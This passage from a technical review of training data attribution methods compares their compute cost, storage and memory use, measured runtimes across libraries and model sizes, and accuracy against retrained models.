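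### Converting everything to gradients

A fairer unit is one gradient on one example. A forward pass counts as a third of a gradient, because the backward pass takes about twice as long. A Hessian-vector product counts as two gradients, in line with the HyDRA paper, where Chen and colleagues say it usually needs two additional backward passes. The budget allows influence functions n Hessian-vector products per test point, close to the 50,000 that Koh and Liang used for 55,000 training images.

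The budget uses 4,000 Downsampling models, each trained on 70% of the data, and 10 checkpoints for TracInCP. At 4 bytes per number, one copy of the network takes up 40 MB of storage. The table excludes the original model, which all the methods need and which takes 1 million gradients to train.

| Method | One-off cost (gradients) | Cost per test point (gradients) | Storage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 5 × 10¹⁰ | 17,000 | 2 TB |
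| Downsampling | 2.8 × 10⁹ | 1,300 | 160 GB |
| Data Shapley, n random orders | 1.25 × 10¹⁵ | 8.3 × 10⁸ | 100 PB |
| Influence functions | 0 | 150,000 | 0 |
| Representer points, with saved features | 17,000 | 0.35 | 128 MB |
| TracInCP | 0 | 500,000 | 400 MB |
| HyDRA, fast version | 1 million | 280 | 2 TB |
| Projected gradients, 10 checkpoints | 500,000, plus projection | 11, plus projection | 8 GB |
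| MAGIC | 0 | 3 to 5 million | 0.9 to 160 GB |

Leave-one-out retraining needs about 50,000 runs of 20 epochs on about 50,000 examples, or 5 × 10¹⁰ gradients. Downsampling needs 4,000 runs of 20 epochs on 35,000 examples, or 2.8 × 10⁹. Once the models exist, a new test point needs only one forward pass through each.

Exact Data Shapley would need 2⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ models, a number with more than 15,000 digits, so the table uses the sampling method with n random orders and no early stopping. This takes 25,000 times as much computation as leave-one-out retraining. Gradient Shapley replaces each retraining with one gradient step, which reduces the training computation to 2.5 × 10⁹, slightly less than Downsampling.

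For each test point, influence functions require Hessian-vector products that take as much computation as 100,000 gradients, followed by 50,000 training gradients. TracInCP requires 50,000 training gradients at each of 10 checkpoints. Using every training step instead of the 10 checkpoints would double the computation and raise the storage from 400 MB to 80 GB.

HyDRA's figure of 280 gradients comes almost entirely from comparing the test gradient with 50,000 vectors of 10 million numbers each. The comparison takes 5 × 10¹¹ multiplications, which equals only about 280 gradients because each ResNet-9 gradient takes so many multiplications. On a fully connected network of the same size, where a gradient takes about three multiplications per parameter, the same comparison would equal about 17,000 gradients.

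MAGIC's range comes from Ilyas and Engstrom's estimate that it takes three to five times as much compute as training. The lower end agrees with the counting rules here, since repeating the run takes 1 million gradients and differentiating its steps takes the equivalent of another 2 million. Its storage depends on how many training states the engineer keeps. A state takes 80 MB for SGD with momentum, which stores one running sum per parameter. Keeping about log₂ T states takes 0.9 GB, and keeping all 2,000 takes 160 GB. The √T strategy from Quirke and colleagues takes about 7 GB.

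### Storage and working memory

Leave-one-out retraining and HyDRA both need 2 TB of storage, and HyDRA also needs 2 TB of working memory to follow all the examples at once. If an engineer saves the parameters from all 2,000 steps, which takes 80 GB, HyDRA can instead process 1,000 examples at a time in 40 GB of memory. The total number of gradients stays the same, because each group needs only the gradients for its own examples.

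Hammoudeh and Lowd mark TracIn as a method whose computation can be shared across many test points, although their table gives it the same full and incremental time. Sharing it requires saving the training gradients. At 10 checkpoints, the full gradients would take up 20 TB, or 8 GB if each one is projected to 4,096 numbers.

*LoRIF* reduces storage further by arranging a layer's projected gradient as a grid and approximating it as the product of two short lists. A 64 × 64 grid then takes 128 numbers instead of 4,096, but this adds another approximation. The k² term in working memory comes from the curvature matrix, which takes up 67 MB when k is 4,096 and 90 GB when k is 150,000. *LoRIF* keeps only the matrix's r largest directions, which reduces the memory from O(k²) to O(kr).

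### How the ranking changes with the number of test points

The next table gives the total compute for the one-off step and all the test points, in millions of gradients. The totals use 4 million gradients per test point for MAGIC and exclude projection.

| Method | 1 test point | 100 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Representer points | 0.017 | 0.017 | 0.020 | 0.052 |
| Influence functions | 0.15 | 15 | 1,500 | 15,000 |
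| TracInCP | 0.5 | 50 | 5,000 | 50,000 |
| Projected gradients | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 1.6 |
| HyDRA, fast version | 1 | 1 | 3.8 | 29 |
| MAGIC | 4 | 400 | 40,000 | 400,000 |
| Downsampling | 2,800 | 2,800 | 2,800 | 2,900 |
| Leave-one-out | 50,000 | 50,000 | 50,000 | 52,000 |

Representer points are fastest throughout because they use only the last layer. Among the other methods, influence functions are fastest for a single test point, but for 100 test points they take about 30 times as long as projected gradients. HyDRA is faster than influence functions for seven or more test points, but it needs 2 TB of storage.

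To find where Downsampling overtakes influence functions, let q be the number of test points and set the two totals equal:

2.8 × 10⁹ + 1,333q = 150,000q

This gives q ≈ 19,000, so influence functions need about half as much compute as Downsampling for the 10,000 images in CIFAR-10's test set. Downsampling needs less compute than TracInCP above about 5,600 test points, and less than MAGIC above a threshold between 560 and 930. Leave-one-out retraining needs less than influence functions only above about 375,000.

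The break-even with influence functions hardly depends on the size of the dataset. With E epochs, Downsampling's one-off cost is 0.7nKE, while influence functions cost 3n per test point. If Downsampling's own cost per test point is small enough to ignore, n cancels:

q ≈ 0.7KE / 3

With 20 epochs, this is about 4.7 test points for every Downsampling model. With a single epoch and the same 4,000 models, the total falls to about 930 test points, because retraining takes a twentieth of the compute while influence functions take the same amount.

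The result is more sensitive to the solver. Koh and Liang found that using one repeat of 5,000 steps, instead of 10 repeats, gave noisier results but still identified the most influential examples. That reduces the computation per test point to 60,000 gradients and moves the break-even to about 48,000 test points. Using EK-FAC, which needs no iterative solver for each query, moves it to about 58,000, not counting the one-off fit.

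### When the test points arrive together

These totals apply when test points arrive one at a time and the engineer recomputes the training gradients for each. If all the test points are known in advance, one pass through the training data can serve many of them. Bergson, the software library from Quirke and colleagues, has a mode that processes the training examples in sequence and saves only their scores, not their gradients.

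For 1,000 test points, TracInCP then needs about 510,000 gradients instead of 500 million. The inner products between training and test gradients, which were negligible before, now add as much compute as 2.8 million gradients, but total compute still falls by a factor of about 150. The 1,000 test gradients take 40 GB of memory at each checkpoint, but the engineer can process one checkpoint at a time.

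Sharing the training gradients helps influence functions less, because every test point still needs its own 50,000 Hessian-vector products. It reduces the computation per test point from 150,000 to about 100,000, which moves the break-even point with Downsampling to about 28,000 test points.

MAGIC can also share work between test points by using the combined backward passes in Chen and colleagues' 2026 paper. Each combined pass needs an additional forward pass that tracks how a change in the example weights alters the final parameters. By the counting rules here, that adds 2 to 3 million gradients, so using 100 combined passes for 500 test points cuts the computation to about a third of that for separate passes, rather than a fifth. Combining passes also reduces accuracy considerably. When Chen and colleagues removed a random 1% of the training data, the average rank correlation between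 predicted and actual changes in loss was 0.45 with 100 combined passes, compared with 0.91 with separate passes.

### The cost of projection

The low totals for projected gradients depend on the projection method. Multiplying a gradient of 10 million numbers by a dense random matrix with 4,096 rows takes 41 billion multiplications, about 23 times as many as computing the gradient. For 50,000 examples at 10 checkpoints, this raises the one-off computation from the equivalent of 500,000 gradients to about 12 million. Projected gradients then need less total computation than influence functions only after about 80 test points, instead of four. Projecting each layer's inputs and output gradients separately, as LoGRA does, avoids most of the extra computation.

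The budget also assumes the 10 checkpoints come from a single training run. If the engineer follows the full TRAK method and trains 10 separate models, training adds at most 10 million gradients. That is far fewer than the 2.8 billion for Downsampling, because TRAK trains 10 models instead of 4,000.

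## Measured time, memory and disk use

The gradient counts in the worked budget leave out disk reads, memory limits and software overhead. Published timings reflect them, but they come from different hardware, models and data, so ratios within one experiment are more reliable than comparisons between papers.

### Early timings

Early influence functions could take several hours per test point, mostly to compute the inverse-Hessian-vector product, which *FastIF* (2020) identifies as a bottleneck. LiSSA's repeated estimates of this product are independent, so several graphics processors (GPUs) can compute them in parallel.

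Arnoldi iteration removed most of this delay. Schioppa and colleagues found it 1,000 to 10,000 times faster than LiSSA, which would cut a three-hour calculation to between 1 and 11 seconds. They also found it about 10 times faster than TracIn.

### Attribution time against training time

Quirke and colleagues timed four methods from their Bergson library on Pythia 160M, a language model with 160 million parameters. The methods were MAGIC, EK-FAC, TrackStar and gradient cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two gradients and ignores curvature. Each run scored 512-token training sequences against a single query on one 80 GB A100 GPU. They increased the training data by three orders of magnitude and plotted each method's time alongside the time to train the model on the same number of tokens.

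Training time is a useful yardstick because training also computes a gradient for every example. Under the worked budget's counting rules, cosine similarity needs about as much computation as one pass of training. EK-FAC and TrackStar need additional computation to estimate curvature, and MAGIC needs three to five times as much computation as the whole training run. Quirke and colleagues estimate that collecting gradients during training adds 17% to the runtime. Those gradients come from the changing parameters, so they are better suited to methods that follow the training run than to methods that use only the final model.

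Quirke and colleagues published these timings as curves. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) give exact times in *dattri-LLM* for several Bergson methods and their own competing library. They trained three models for 16 steps on 512 sequences of 128 tokens, then scored 64 queries using one B200 GPU (183 GB of memory) and 1 TB of disk space. The times exclude training.

| Method and library | GPT-2 (124M) | Qwen2.5 (1.5B) | OLMo-3 (7B) |
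|---|---|---|---|
| MAGIC, Bergson | 1,265 s | Out of GPU memory | Out of GPU memory |
| SOURCE, Bergson | 846 s | 28,026 s | Out of disk space |
| EK-FAC, Bergson | 171 s | 4,560 s | Out of GPU memory |
| EK-FAC, dattri-LLM | 17 s | 447 s | 3,444 s |
| EK-FAC with projection, dattri-LLM | 15 s | 50 s | 126 s |
| TrackStar, Bergson | 34 s | 289 s | 368 s |
| AdamW-influence on sampled gradient entries, dattri-LLM | 28 s | 103 s | 170 s |

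MAGIC took about 20 seconds per query on GPT-2, because every query needs its own backward pass through training. TrackStar took 34 seconds for all 64 queries. The gap would probably be much smaller for a single query, since most of TrackStar's work doesn't depend on the number of queries.

On the larger models, several methods ran out of memory or disk space. MAGIC exceeded 183 GB of memory on the 1.5-billion-parameter model, although its derived working memory is O(n + p) and the model's full training state takes up only about 25 GB. The probable reason is that differentiating through a training step requires keeping that step's intermediate results. SOURCE used eight checkpoints, and at four bytes per parameter these take up about 220 GB for the 7-billion-parameter model. Its curvature matrices probably account for much of the remaining disk use.

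Limited memory also makes a method slower. OLMo-3 has 56 times as many parameters as GPT-2, but dattri-LLM's unprojected EK-FAC took about 200 times as long on it. The library could score all 64 queries at once on GPT-2, but had enough memory for only four at a time on OLMo-3, so it needed 16 rounds. With projected gradients, the time rose only eightfold.

### Storing a gradient whole or as two factors

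The inputs and output gradients that K-FAC uses also offer a second way to store a gradient. For a layer with M inputs and P outputs, the gradient for a text of s tokens is a sum of s products, one per token. A library can store the sum, which has MP numbers, or the inputs and output gradients for every token, which have s(M + P) numbers. Both forms are exact. The factors take up less space when

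s < MP / (M + P)

For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, storing a gradient as factors takes less space than storing it whole if the text is shorter than 500 tokens. For the widest layers of Qwen2.5-3B, which connect 2,048 units to 11,008, this threshold is about 1,700 tokens. Projecting both the input and output sides to 64 numbers lowers it to 32 tokens, and almost every training text is longer than that. It is therefore usually better to store factors if the gradients are not projected, and whole gradients if they are.

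Text length also affects which form of the gradient is faster to compare. Comparing factors pairs every token in one text with every token in the other, which takes s²(M + P) multiplications for two texts of s tokens each. Building a whole gradient takes sMP multiplications per text, and each comparison then takes MP more. For one query and eight training texts on the 1,000 by 1,000 layer, factors are faster up to about 560 tokens per text. With more comparisons per text, whole gradients become faster at shorter lengths, because the library builds each one once and reuses it.

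For each layer and operation, the dattri-LLM library estimates whether building whole gradients or using factors would take fewer resources, then uses that method. Liu and colleagues tested this on Pythia-410M with texts of 32 to 2,048 tokens. The automatic choice was never more than about 2.8% slower than the faster fixed method. Always building whole gradients took 16 to 50% longer for texts of up to 512 tokens, and used 4.8 times as much memory at 32 tokens. Always using factors took about 17% longer at 2,048 tokens.

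### Throughput and memory from 0.5 to 110 billion parameters

Liu and colleagues compared dattri-LLM with three other libraries on Qwen language models of eight sizes. The others were Bergson, LogIX (which uses LoGRA's projection) and Kronfluence (which implements K-FAC and EK-FAC). Each run scored 512 sequences of 512 tokens on four H200 GPUs with 141 GB of memory each. Runs used one query for models up to 32 billion parameters and four for the two larger models. The table gives training sequences scored per second, and a dash means the library ran out of memory.

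| Method | Library | 0.5B | 3B | 14B | 110B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient inner product | dattri-LLM | 613 | 186 | 49.9 | 6.9 |
| | Bergson | 68.8 | 43.2 | 24.6 | 4.9 |
| | LogIX | 65.8 | 34.8 | 17.2 | – |
| | Kronfluence | 177 | 64.4 | – | – |
| EK-FAC | dattri-LLM | 337 | 116 | 38.6 | 5.6 |
| | Bergson | 2.9 | 1.0 | – | – |
| | LogIX | 49.9 | 25.6 | 12.2 | – |
| | Kronfluence | 8.3 | 1.0 | – | – |

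On average, dattri-LLM was 3.2 times as fast as the fastest competing library, but the libraries didn't all run with the same settings. Kronfluence ran without projection, and both Kronfluence and Bergson used full-size curvature matrices for EK-FAC. LogIX is the fairest comparison for the curvature methods because it projected gradients to the same size as dattri-LLM did. On those methods, dattri-LLM was on average 3.8 times as fast as LogIX for models of up to 32 billion parameters.

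The short workload probably exaggerates some of the gaps as well. On the smallest model, dattri-LLM computed the gradient inner products in 0.8 seconds and Bergson in 7.4, so a few seconds of software overhead would explain most of the ninefold difference. At 110 billion parameters, dattri-LLM was only 1.4 times as fast. In a longer test on Pythia-410M, with equal batch sizes and one A40 GPU, projected gradient inner products took 41 seconds with dattri-LLM and 39 with Bergson. Most of that time went to computing the gradients, so a library could save little time elsewhere.

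Throughput also fell more slowly than the formulas predict as model size grew. The largest Qwen model has about 230 times as many parameters as the smallest, but dattri-LLM's gradient inner products were only 89 times slower on it. This is probably because small models leave much of a modern GPU idle.

Adding curvature greatly increased runtime only without projection. EK-FAC took 1.8 times as long as gradient inner products in dattri-LLM on the smallest model, and 1.2 times as long on the largest. In Bergson, it took 24 times as long on the smallest model. That ratio would shrink with a larger training set, because a library factorises each curvature matrix once, regardless of how many sequences it scores.

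Full-size curvature matrices also take a lot of memory. Each of the 108 wide layers in Qwen2.5-3B has 22.5 million weights, but K-FAC's two matrices for each layer hold 125 million numbers in total. At four bytes per number, the matrices for these layers alone take up about 54 GB, compared with 6 GB for the whole model at two bytes per parameter. At a batch size of one, EK-FAC on this model used 91 GB with Bergson and 74 GB with Kronfluence, but 13 GB with dattri-LLM and 8 GB with LogIX.

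LogIX used the least memory here, but it can't split one model across several GPUs. Only dattri-LLM completed EK-FAC at 110 billion parameters, using about 476 GB across all four GPUs. Quirke and colleagues also found, on a machine with eight A100s, that computing curvature limits model size. Bergson handled gradient inner products on a 72-billion-parameter model, but EK-FAC only on models of up to 14 billion parameters.

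### How LoRIF reduces disk reads and curvature memory

*LoRIF* identifies two bottlenecks in methods that save projected gradients. Scoring a query requires reading every training example's saved gradients from disk, and it also requires a k × k curvature matrix for each layer, where k is the projection size. A larger k gives more accurate scores but makes both the gradients and the matrices larger.

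To address the first bottleneck, LoRIF replaces each grid of projected values with two short lists, u and v, so the entry in row a and column b becomes u_a × v_b. An iterative procedure finds the two lists that best fit the grid. In the widest layers of GPT-2 small, reducing each side eightfold gives a grid of 96 by 384, or 36,864 numbers, while the two lists hold 480 in total. The inner product of two gradients is then (u · u′)(v · v′), where u′ and v′ are the second gradient's lists, so LoRIF never has to rebuild the grids.

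LoRIF can add more pairs of lists for a closer fit. In tests on GPT-2 small, though, making the grid four times larger improved accuracy more than using four times as many pairs, and only doubled the storage.

For the second bottleneck, LoRIF finds the r directions, v₁ to v_r, in which the training gradients have the most curvature. With hⱼ for the curvature in direction j and λ for damping, the score is

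(1/λ) g_test · gᵢ − Σ [hⱼ / (λ(hⱼ + λ))] (g_test · vⱼ)(gᵢ · vⱼ)

The first term assumes every direction has zero curvature, so only the damping λ limits its weight. The sum then corrects the r measured directions, reducing the weight of each from 1/λ to 1/(hⱼ + λ). If λ is 1 and a direction has curvature 99, its weight falls from 1 to 0.01. Schioppa and colleagues' Arnoldi method drops the directions it hasn't measured, while LoRIF assumes they have zero curvature and keeps them at weight 1/λ. Storing 4,096 measured directions in place of the 90 GB matrix in the worked budget would take about 2.5 GB.

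The main timing test used GPT-2 small, 233,000 training sequences and 1,000 queries, on one H200 GPU with a fast solid-state disk. LoGRA took 211 seconds and spent 96% of them loading gradients. Its files took up 575 GiB (a GiB is about 1.07 GB), so it read about 2.8 GiB per second. Storing two lists per grid cut the total to 11 seconds, and keeping only the largest curvature directions cut it to 7. LoGRA also took 211 seconds in a separate test with 487 queries, as expected when reading the same files takes nearly all the time.

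That 30-fold speed-up is for grids of equal size, where LoRIF's approximations make its scores less accurate. In one pair of configurations with similar accuracy, LoGRA took 16.4 seconds and LoRIF took 2.9. LoRIF's most accurate configuration took 287 seconds, longer than LoGRA's 211.

Large grids need both approximations. With each side reduced only fourfold, the full curvature matrix did not fit in the available memory. Keeping 4,096 directions but storing whole grids took 2,298 GiB and 932 seconds for 487 queries. Using both approximations took 16.6 GiB and 25.5 seconds, but accuracy fell considerably.

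The largest test used Apertus-70B, a language model with 70 billion parameters, and 3.8 million of its fine-tuning examples. LoGRA needed 1,815 GiB of storage and took 1,088 seconds to process 1,000 queries. LoRIF needed 334 GiB and 223 seconds with a smaller grid, or 1,335 GiB and 844 seconds with a larger grid. Both LoRIF versions scored higher than LoGRA on the paper's accuracy test for large models. They also took longer to prepare, so the smaller-grid version saves time overall only after about 25 batches of 1,000 queries, and the more accurate larger-grid version only after about 295.

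### Surrogates that pay the cost in advance

A surrogate is a small model that learns to reproduce the scores of a slower estimator. Kachler, Sileo and Denis (2026), in *Influcoder*, trained one for language models:

1. Compute gradients of the large model on a few thousand training examples and queries. To save time, use only the gradients of a small adapter, a set of extra weights added to the model for fine-tuning.
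2. Compute the cosine similarity between each example's gradient and each query's gradient.
3. Train a small text encoder, a model that turns a text into a list of numbers, until the similarities between its lists rank the examples in nearly the same order.
4. Score new examples with the encoder alone.

With a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model as the target, Influcoder's 68-million-parameter encoder processed examples 35 times as fast as LoGRA. It was 18 times as fast as LoGRA run on a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model, which an engineer might substitute for the target because it needs less compute. These ratios exclude set-up time. With set-up included, Influcoder took less total time than LoGRA on the smaller model after about 25,000 examples.

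On smaller datasets, Influcoder spends most of its time on set-up. In a search for toxic examples among about 10,000 conversations, it took 247 seconds to set up and 126 to score, compared with 1,373 for direct gradient comparison. In a search for the sources of facts among 5,473 candidates, it took 462 seconds to set up and 7 to score, compared with 889 for direct gradient comparison. Influcoder saved less than half the total time in the second task, even though its scoring was more than 100 times as fast.

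The encoder also needs training data similar to the data it will score. Kachler and colleagues trained one on examples from Dolly, a set of instructions and answers. Its rankings correlated at 0.60 with the gradient rankings on other Dolly examples, but at only 0.06 on web pages. An engineer with a new kind of data would therefore probably have to repeat the set-up.

*Distilling Diffusion Score Discrepancy for Efficient Training Data Attribution* (Liu, Serrà and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise in steps. Its gradient-based estimator, TID, compares images at 32 noise levels, so each scoring pass over the 50,000 images of CIFAR-10 computes 1.6 million training gradients. Saving them all would take about a petabyte. The surrogate, TIDE, is a network with 3.2 million parameters that learns to reproduce TID's rankings. It converts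 the diffusion model's internal activations for each image into 768 numbers.

TIDE needs 32 forward passes for a new query. If 20 queries share one TID pass, each query accounts for about 80,000 gradients, which take as much computation as 240,000 forward passes. TIDE therefore needs about 7,500 times less computation per query, roughly in line with the four to five orders of magnitude that Liu and colleagues report. TIDE can attribute an image faster than the diffusion model generates one.

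Setting up TIDE took 3.8 hours for CIFAR-10 on one H100 GPU. TID took 1.7 hours to estimate its curvature, and a scoring pass should take about as long because it needs the same number of gradients. If so, TIDE would save time from the second or third batch of queries onward. Liu and colleagues put TIDE's storage at 0.15 GB, but this counts only one list of numbers per image. Their formula requires one list per noise level, so 32 noise levels need about 4.9 GB. Like Influcoder, TIDE works only for the model and dataset it was trained on.

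### Which cost dominates

*LoRIF* reports separate timings for three stages: computing and saving the gradients, preparing the curvature, and scoring a batch of queries. The batches contain 487 queries for GPT-2 and 1,000 for the larger models.

| Model | Method | Gradients | Curvature | One batch of queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | LoGRA | 23.5 min | 13 min | 3.5 min |
| GPT-2 small | LoRIF, most accurate | 59 min | 5 h | 4.8 min |
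| OLMo-3-7B | LoGRA | 67.5 h | 13.5 min | 13 min |
| OLMo-3-7B | LoRIF, larger grid | 70 h | 2 h | 7.8 min |
| Apertus-70B | LoGRA | 180 h | 18 min | 18 min |
| Apertus-70B | LoRIF, faster | 185 h | 30 min | 3.7 min |

For the two large models, computing gradients takes almost all the preparation time. Apertus-70B took more than a week on two H200 GPUs. LoGRA would have to score about 600 batches, or 600,000 queries, before total query time matched the preparation time. Compressed storage or a faster disk can't shorten the gradient stage much, because the model still has to process every training example.

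Computing curvature takes most of the runtime when the model is small and the approximation is detailed. In LoRIF's most accurate configuration for GPT-2, curvature took five times as long as gradients. Curvature can also take most of the runtime when unprojected EK-FAC is used on larger models, as the Bergson and Kronfluence results show, but memory may run out there before runtime becomes the limit.

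Once the index exists, reading from disk takes most of the time for new queries. Scoring takes much longer without saved gradients. EK-FAC stored only 2.1 GiB for GPT-2 small but took 20 hours to score 487 queries, partly because it recomputed the training gradients. Recomputation is unlikely to explain all of that time, since LoGRA could compute and save small projections of the same gradients in 15 minutes. Handling full-size gradients probably took most of the remaining time.

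Faster disk reading makes little difference for a single batch of queries. On Apertus-70B, the faster version of LoRIF takes about six hours longer to prepare than LoGRA, then saves about 14 minutes per batch.

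## Accuracy against retrained models and on practical tasks

The standard accuracy test for influence estimators is the linear datamodelling score (LDS). It measures how well an estimator's scores predict what happens when someone retrains the model without part of the data. For one test point, the procedure is:

1. Pick M random groups of training examples, all the same size.
2. Retrain the model without each group and record its loss at the test point.
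3. For each group, add up the estimator's scores for the examples in it. The sum is the predicted rise in loss from leaving the group out.
4. Compute the Spearman correlation between the M predictions and the M recorded losses. It compares only their order, and is 1 if the orders match, around 0 if they have nothing in common and −1 if one reverses the other.

Researchers then average the result over many test points.

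In the three-number example, leaving out two numbers at a time gives three groups. Each prediction below is the sum of the exact leave-one-out scores for the two numbers left out. Those scores are +1.5 for the 1, +0.625 for the 2 and −0.375 for the 6.

| Left out | Trained θ | Measured loss | Predicted rise in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 6 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 1 and 6 | 2 | 0 | 1.125 |
| 1 and 2 | 6 | 8 | 2.125 |

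The predictions put the top two rows in the wrong order, so the LDS is 0.5, even though every leave-one-out score is exact. Each score measures the effect of removing one number while the other two remain, and the effect of removing numbers together isn't the sum of these separate effects. If the test left out one number at a time, the same scores would get an LDS of 1. A low LDS can therefore mean that the scores are wrong or that the examples interact. Interactions matter more when the test removes more data.

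Chen and colleagues show that when the effects do add up, the correlation over random groups equals the correlation between the estimated and true scores over all the training examples. Their proof is for the Pearson correlation, which usually rises and falls with Spearman's. The LDS therefore measures the accuracy of the whole list of scores. It gives less information about whether the ten highest-scoring examples are the right ten, which engineers often want to know.

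A leave-one-out test checks single examples directly, but training noise can hide the effect of removing one. Leaving out a group produces a larger, more easily measured change. A TSLOO test avoids the noise by repeating one recorded run without the example. It needs only one extra run per example, but its results apply only to the recorded run, and it doesn't test predictions about groups.

The LDS also has two versions, and their results aren't comparable. Ilyas and Engstrom give every retrained model the same starting parameters and batch order as the original, so any change in loss comes from the data. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* instead averages each group's loss over models trained with different random choices. The average still contains some noise that no estimator can predict, so even a perfect one would score below 1. This version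 also takes more retraining. The paper's GPT-2 test used 100 groups and 1,000 fine-tuned models.

### MAGIC against three approximate methods

Quirke and colleagues used the LDS to compare four methods in their Bergson library. They fine-tuned GPT-2 on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and scored the training data for 50 test sequences. They then retrained the model 400 times with some of the training data removed. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals, which they estimated by resampling the 400 models.

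| Method | LDS | Pearson correlation |
|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | 0.983 ± 0.005 | 0.979 ± 0.006 |
| SOURCE | 0.387 ± 0.039 | 0.431 ± 0.048 |
| EK-FAC | 0.257 ± 0.015 | 0.295 ± 0.016 |
| TrackStar | 0.184 ± 0.015 | 0.206 ± 0.015 |

Judging by the squared Pearson correlation, MAGIC's scores explain roughly 96% of the variation in the retrained losses, compared with 19% for SOURCE, 9% for EK-FAC and 4% for TrackStar. Accuracy falls as the methods approximate more, from MAGIC, which computes an exact derivative, to TrackStar, which compressed each layer's gradient to 1,024 numbers in this test.

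The test probably favours MAGIC. A score of 0.983 means training noise had almost no effect, so the retrained models must have used the same random choices as the original. MAGIC predicts how that particular run would have changed, while an estimator that captured the average effect over many runs would score lower on this test.

MAGIC's accuracy also has to be weighed against the compute it uses. Each test point takes three to five times the compute of training, so scoring 50 test points takes as much as 150 to 250 training runs. The 400 models retrained to check MAGIC could have been reused for any number of test points, with one forward pass per model for each point. Beyond 80 to 133 test points, MAGIC would have used more compute than the retraining.

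The results agree with the original MAGIC paper, in which Ilyas and Engstrom compared it with TRAK and EK-FAC on three models:

- For a ResNet-9 image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, MAGIC's LDS was 0.96 when they left out a random 1% of the data. Existing methods reached about 0.25.
- For Gemma-2B, a language model with 2 billion parameters, they fine-tuned a small adapter on about 300,000 instructions and answers. MAGIC scored 0.97, and the other methods did no better than chance.
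- For GPT-2 on WikiText, MAGIC scored close to 1 and the others stayed below 0.4.

MAGIC also predicted the size of each loss, which the LDS doesn't measure. The predictions from TRAK and EK-FAC were not of the right order of magnitude, so Ilyas and Engstrom had to rescale them to plot them on the same chart. This matters to an engineer who needs to know how much the loss will rise, but not to one who only wants a ranking.

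Predictions from the exact derivative become less accurate as the change to the data grows. Chen and colleagues trained their own ResNet-9 models and measured an LDS of 0.91 for MAGIC with 1% of the data removed and 0.78 with 5% removed. On a 92-million-parameter language model fine-tuned on short stories, the LDS stayed above 0.99 in both cases, probably because fine-tuning starts from a trained model and changes it less, so a linear prediction stays accurate for larger changes to the data.

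### Accuracy for a given amount of time

Liu and colleagues plotted accuracy against speed for the 16-step runs in their dattri-LLM timing test. For each of 50 sequences from the 512 in the training set, they repeated the run without that sequence and recorded the loss on the 64 queries. The table gives the rank correlation between each method's scores and these TSLOO results, with the time to score all 64 queries in brackets.

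| Method | GPT-2 (124M) | Qwen2.5 (1.5B) | OLMo-3 (7B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW-influence, full gradients | 0.845 (1,137 s) | – | – |
| MAGIC | 0.833 (1,265 s) | – | – |
| SOURCE | 0.773 (846 s) | 0.275 (28,026 s) | – |
| AdamW-influence, 8,192 entries per layer | 0.762 (28 s) | 0.639 (103 s) | 0.633 (170 s) |
| AdamW-influence, 512 entries per layer | 0.680 (10 s) | 0.526 (51 s) | 0.437 (73 s) |
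| EK-FAC with projection, dattri-LLM | 0.699 (15 s) | 0.420 (50 s) | 0.303 (126 s) |
| EK-FAC, dattri-LLM | 0.664 (17 s) | 0.434 (447 s) | 0.402 (3,444 s) |
| TrackStar | 0.523 (34 s) | 0.332 (289 s) | 0.374 (368 s) |

A dash means the method ran out of GPU memory or disk space. The sampled versions of AdamW-influence pick a random set of gradient entries in each layer, compute scores from those entries alone, and average the results over ten such sets.

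On GPT-2, the most accurate method took 40 times as long as the version with 8,192 entries, and its correlation was only 0.083 higher. On the larger models, AdamW-influence could only be run with sampling, and the sampled version was still more accurate than every other method that finished. SOURCE took almost eight hours on Qwen2.5 and was less accurate than projected EK-FAC, which took 50 seconds.

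The comparison suits AdamW-influence because TSLOO is the quantity it estimates. Three of dattri-LLM's developers also helped design AdamW-influence. Each model had only one training run, so the 0.012 difference between AdamW-influence and MAGIC on GPT-2 is too small to rank them.

EK-FAC did much better here than in Bergson's test, probably because the run was short. After only 16 small steps, the final model's gradients are still close to those from earlier in training, so a method that uses only the final model misses little. On a long training run, results should be nearer to Bergson's.

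MAGIC did worse here, at 0.833 against 0.983, and AdamW may explain this. On the first step, AdamW's running averages contain only the current gradient, so it moves almost every parameter by the same amount, in a direction set by the gradient's sign. Removing an example can flip some of these signs, which a derivative doesn't predict. The first few steps are a large part of a 16-step run but a small part of Bergson's, which had about 290 steps. Quirke and colleagues also added a constant under AdamW's square root that makes the flips less abrupt.

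Projecting the gradients for EK-FAC raised the correlation slightly on GPT-2 but lowered it from 0.402 to 0.303 on OLMo-3. But EK-FAC without projection took 27 times as long on OLMo-3, and sampled AdamW-influence was faster and more accurate than either version.

### What better curvature buys

Two papers from 2025 found that a more accurate inverse-Hessian-vector product usually leads to more accurate influence scores, but the gain depends on the network and how long it has been trained.

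ASTRA, the method in *Better Training Data Attribution*, starts from EK-FAC's answer and corrects it. Let x be the current estimate of the product, G the Gauss-Newton matrix, λ the damping and P the damped EK-FAC approximation of G. Each step computes

x ← x + α P⁻¹ [g_test − (G + λI)x]

The expression in square brackets is zero when x is exact, so it measures the remaining error. P⁻¹ converts the error into a correction, and α sets the step size. Suppose the damped curvature in some direction is 0.001, EK-FAC estimates it as 0.002, and the test gradient is 1. The right answer is 1,000, and EK-FAC gives 500. With α = 1, the next three corrections give 750, 875 and 937.5, bringing the error below 10%. LiSSA needs about 2,300 steps to bring the error down to 10%. With real networks and random batches, ASTRA used α = 0.01 and usually converged in fewer than 200 steps.

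Stopping LiSSA early, after J steps of size α, has about the same effect as adding damping of 1/(αJ). For 1,000 steps of size 0.1, the extra damping is 0.01, so an engineer who sets a damping constant much smaller than 0.01 gets far more damping than they intended.

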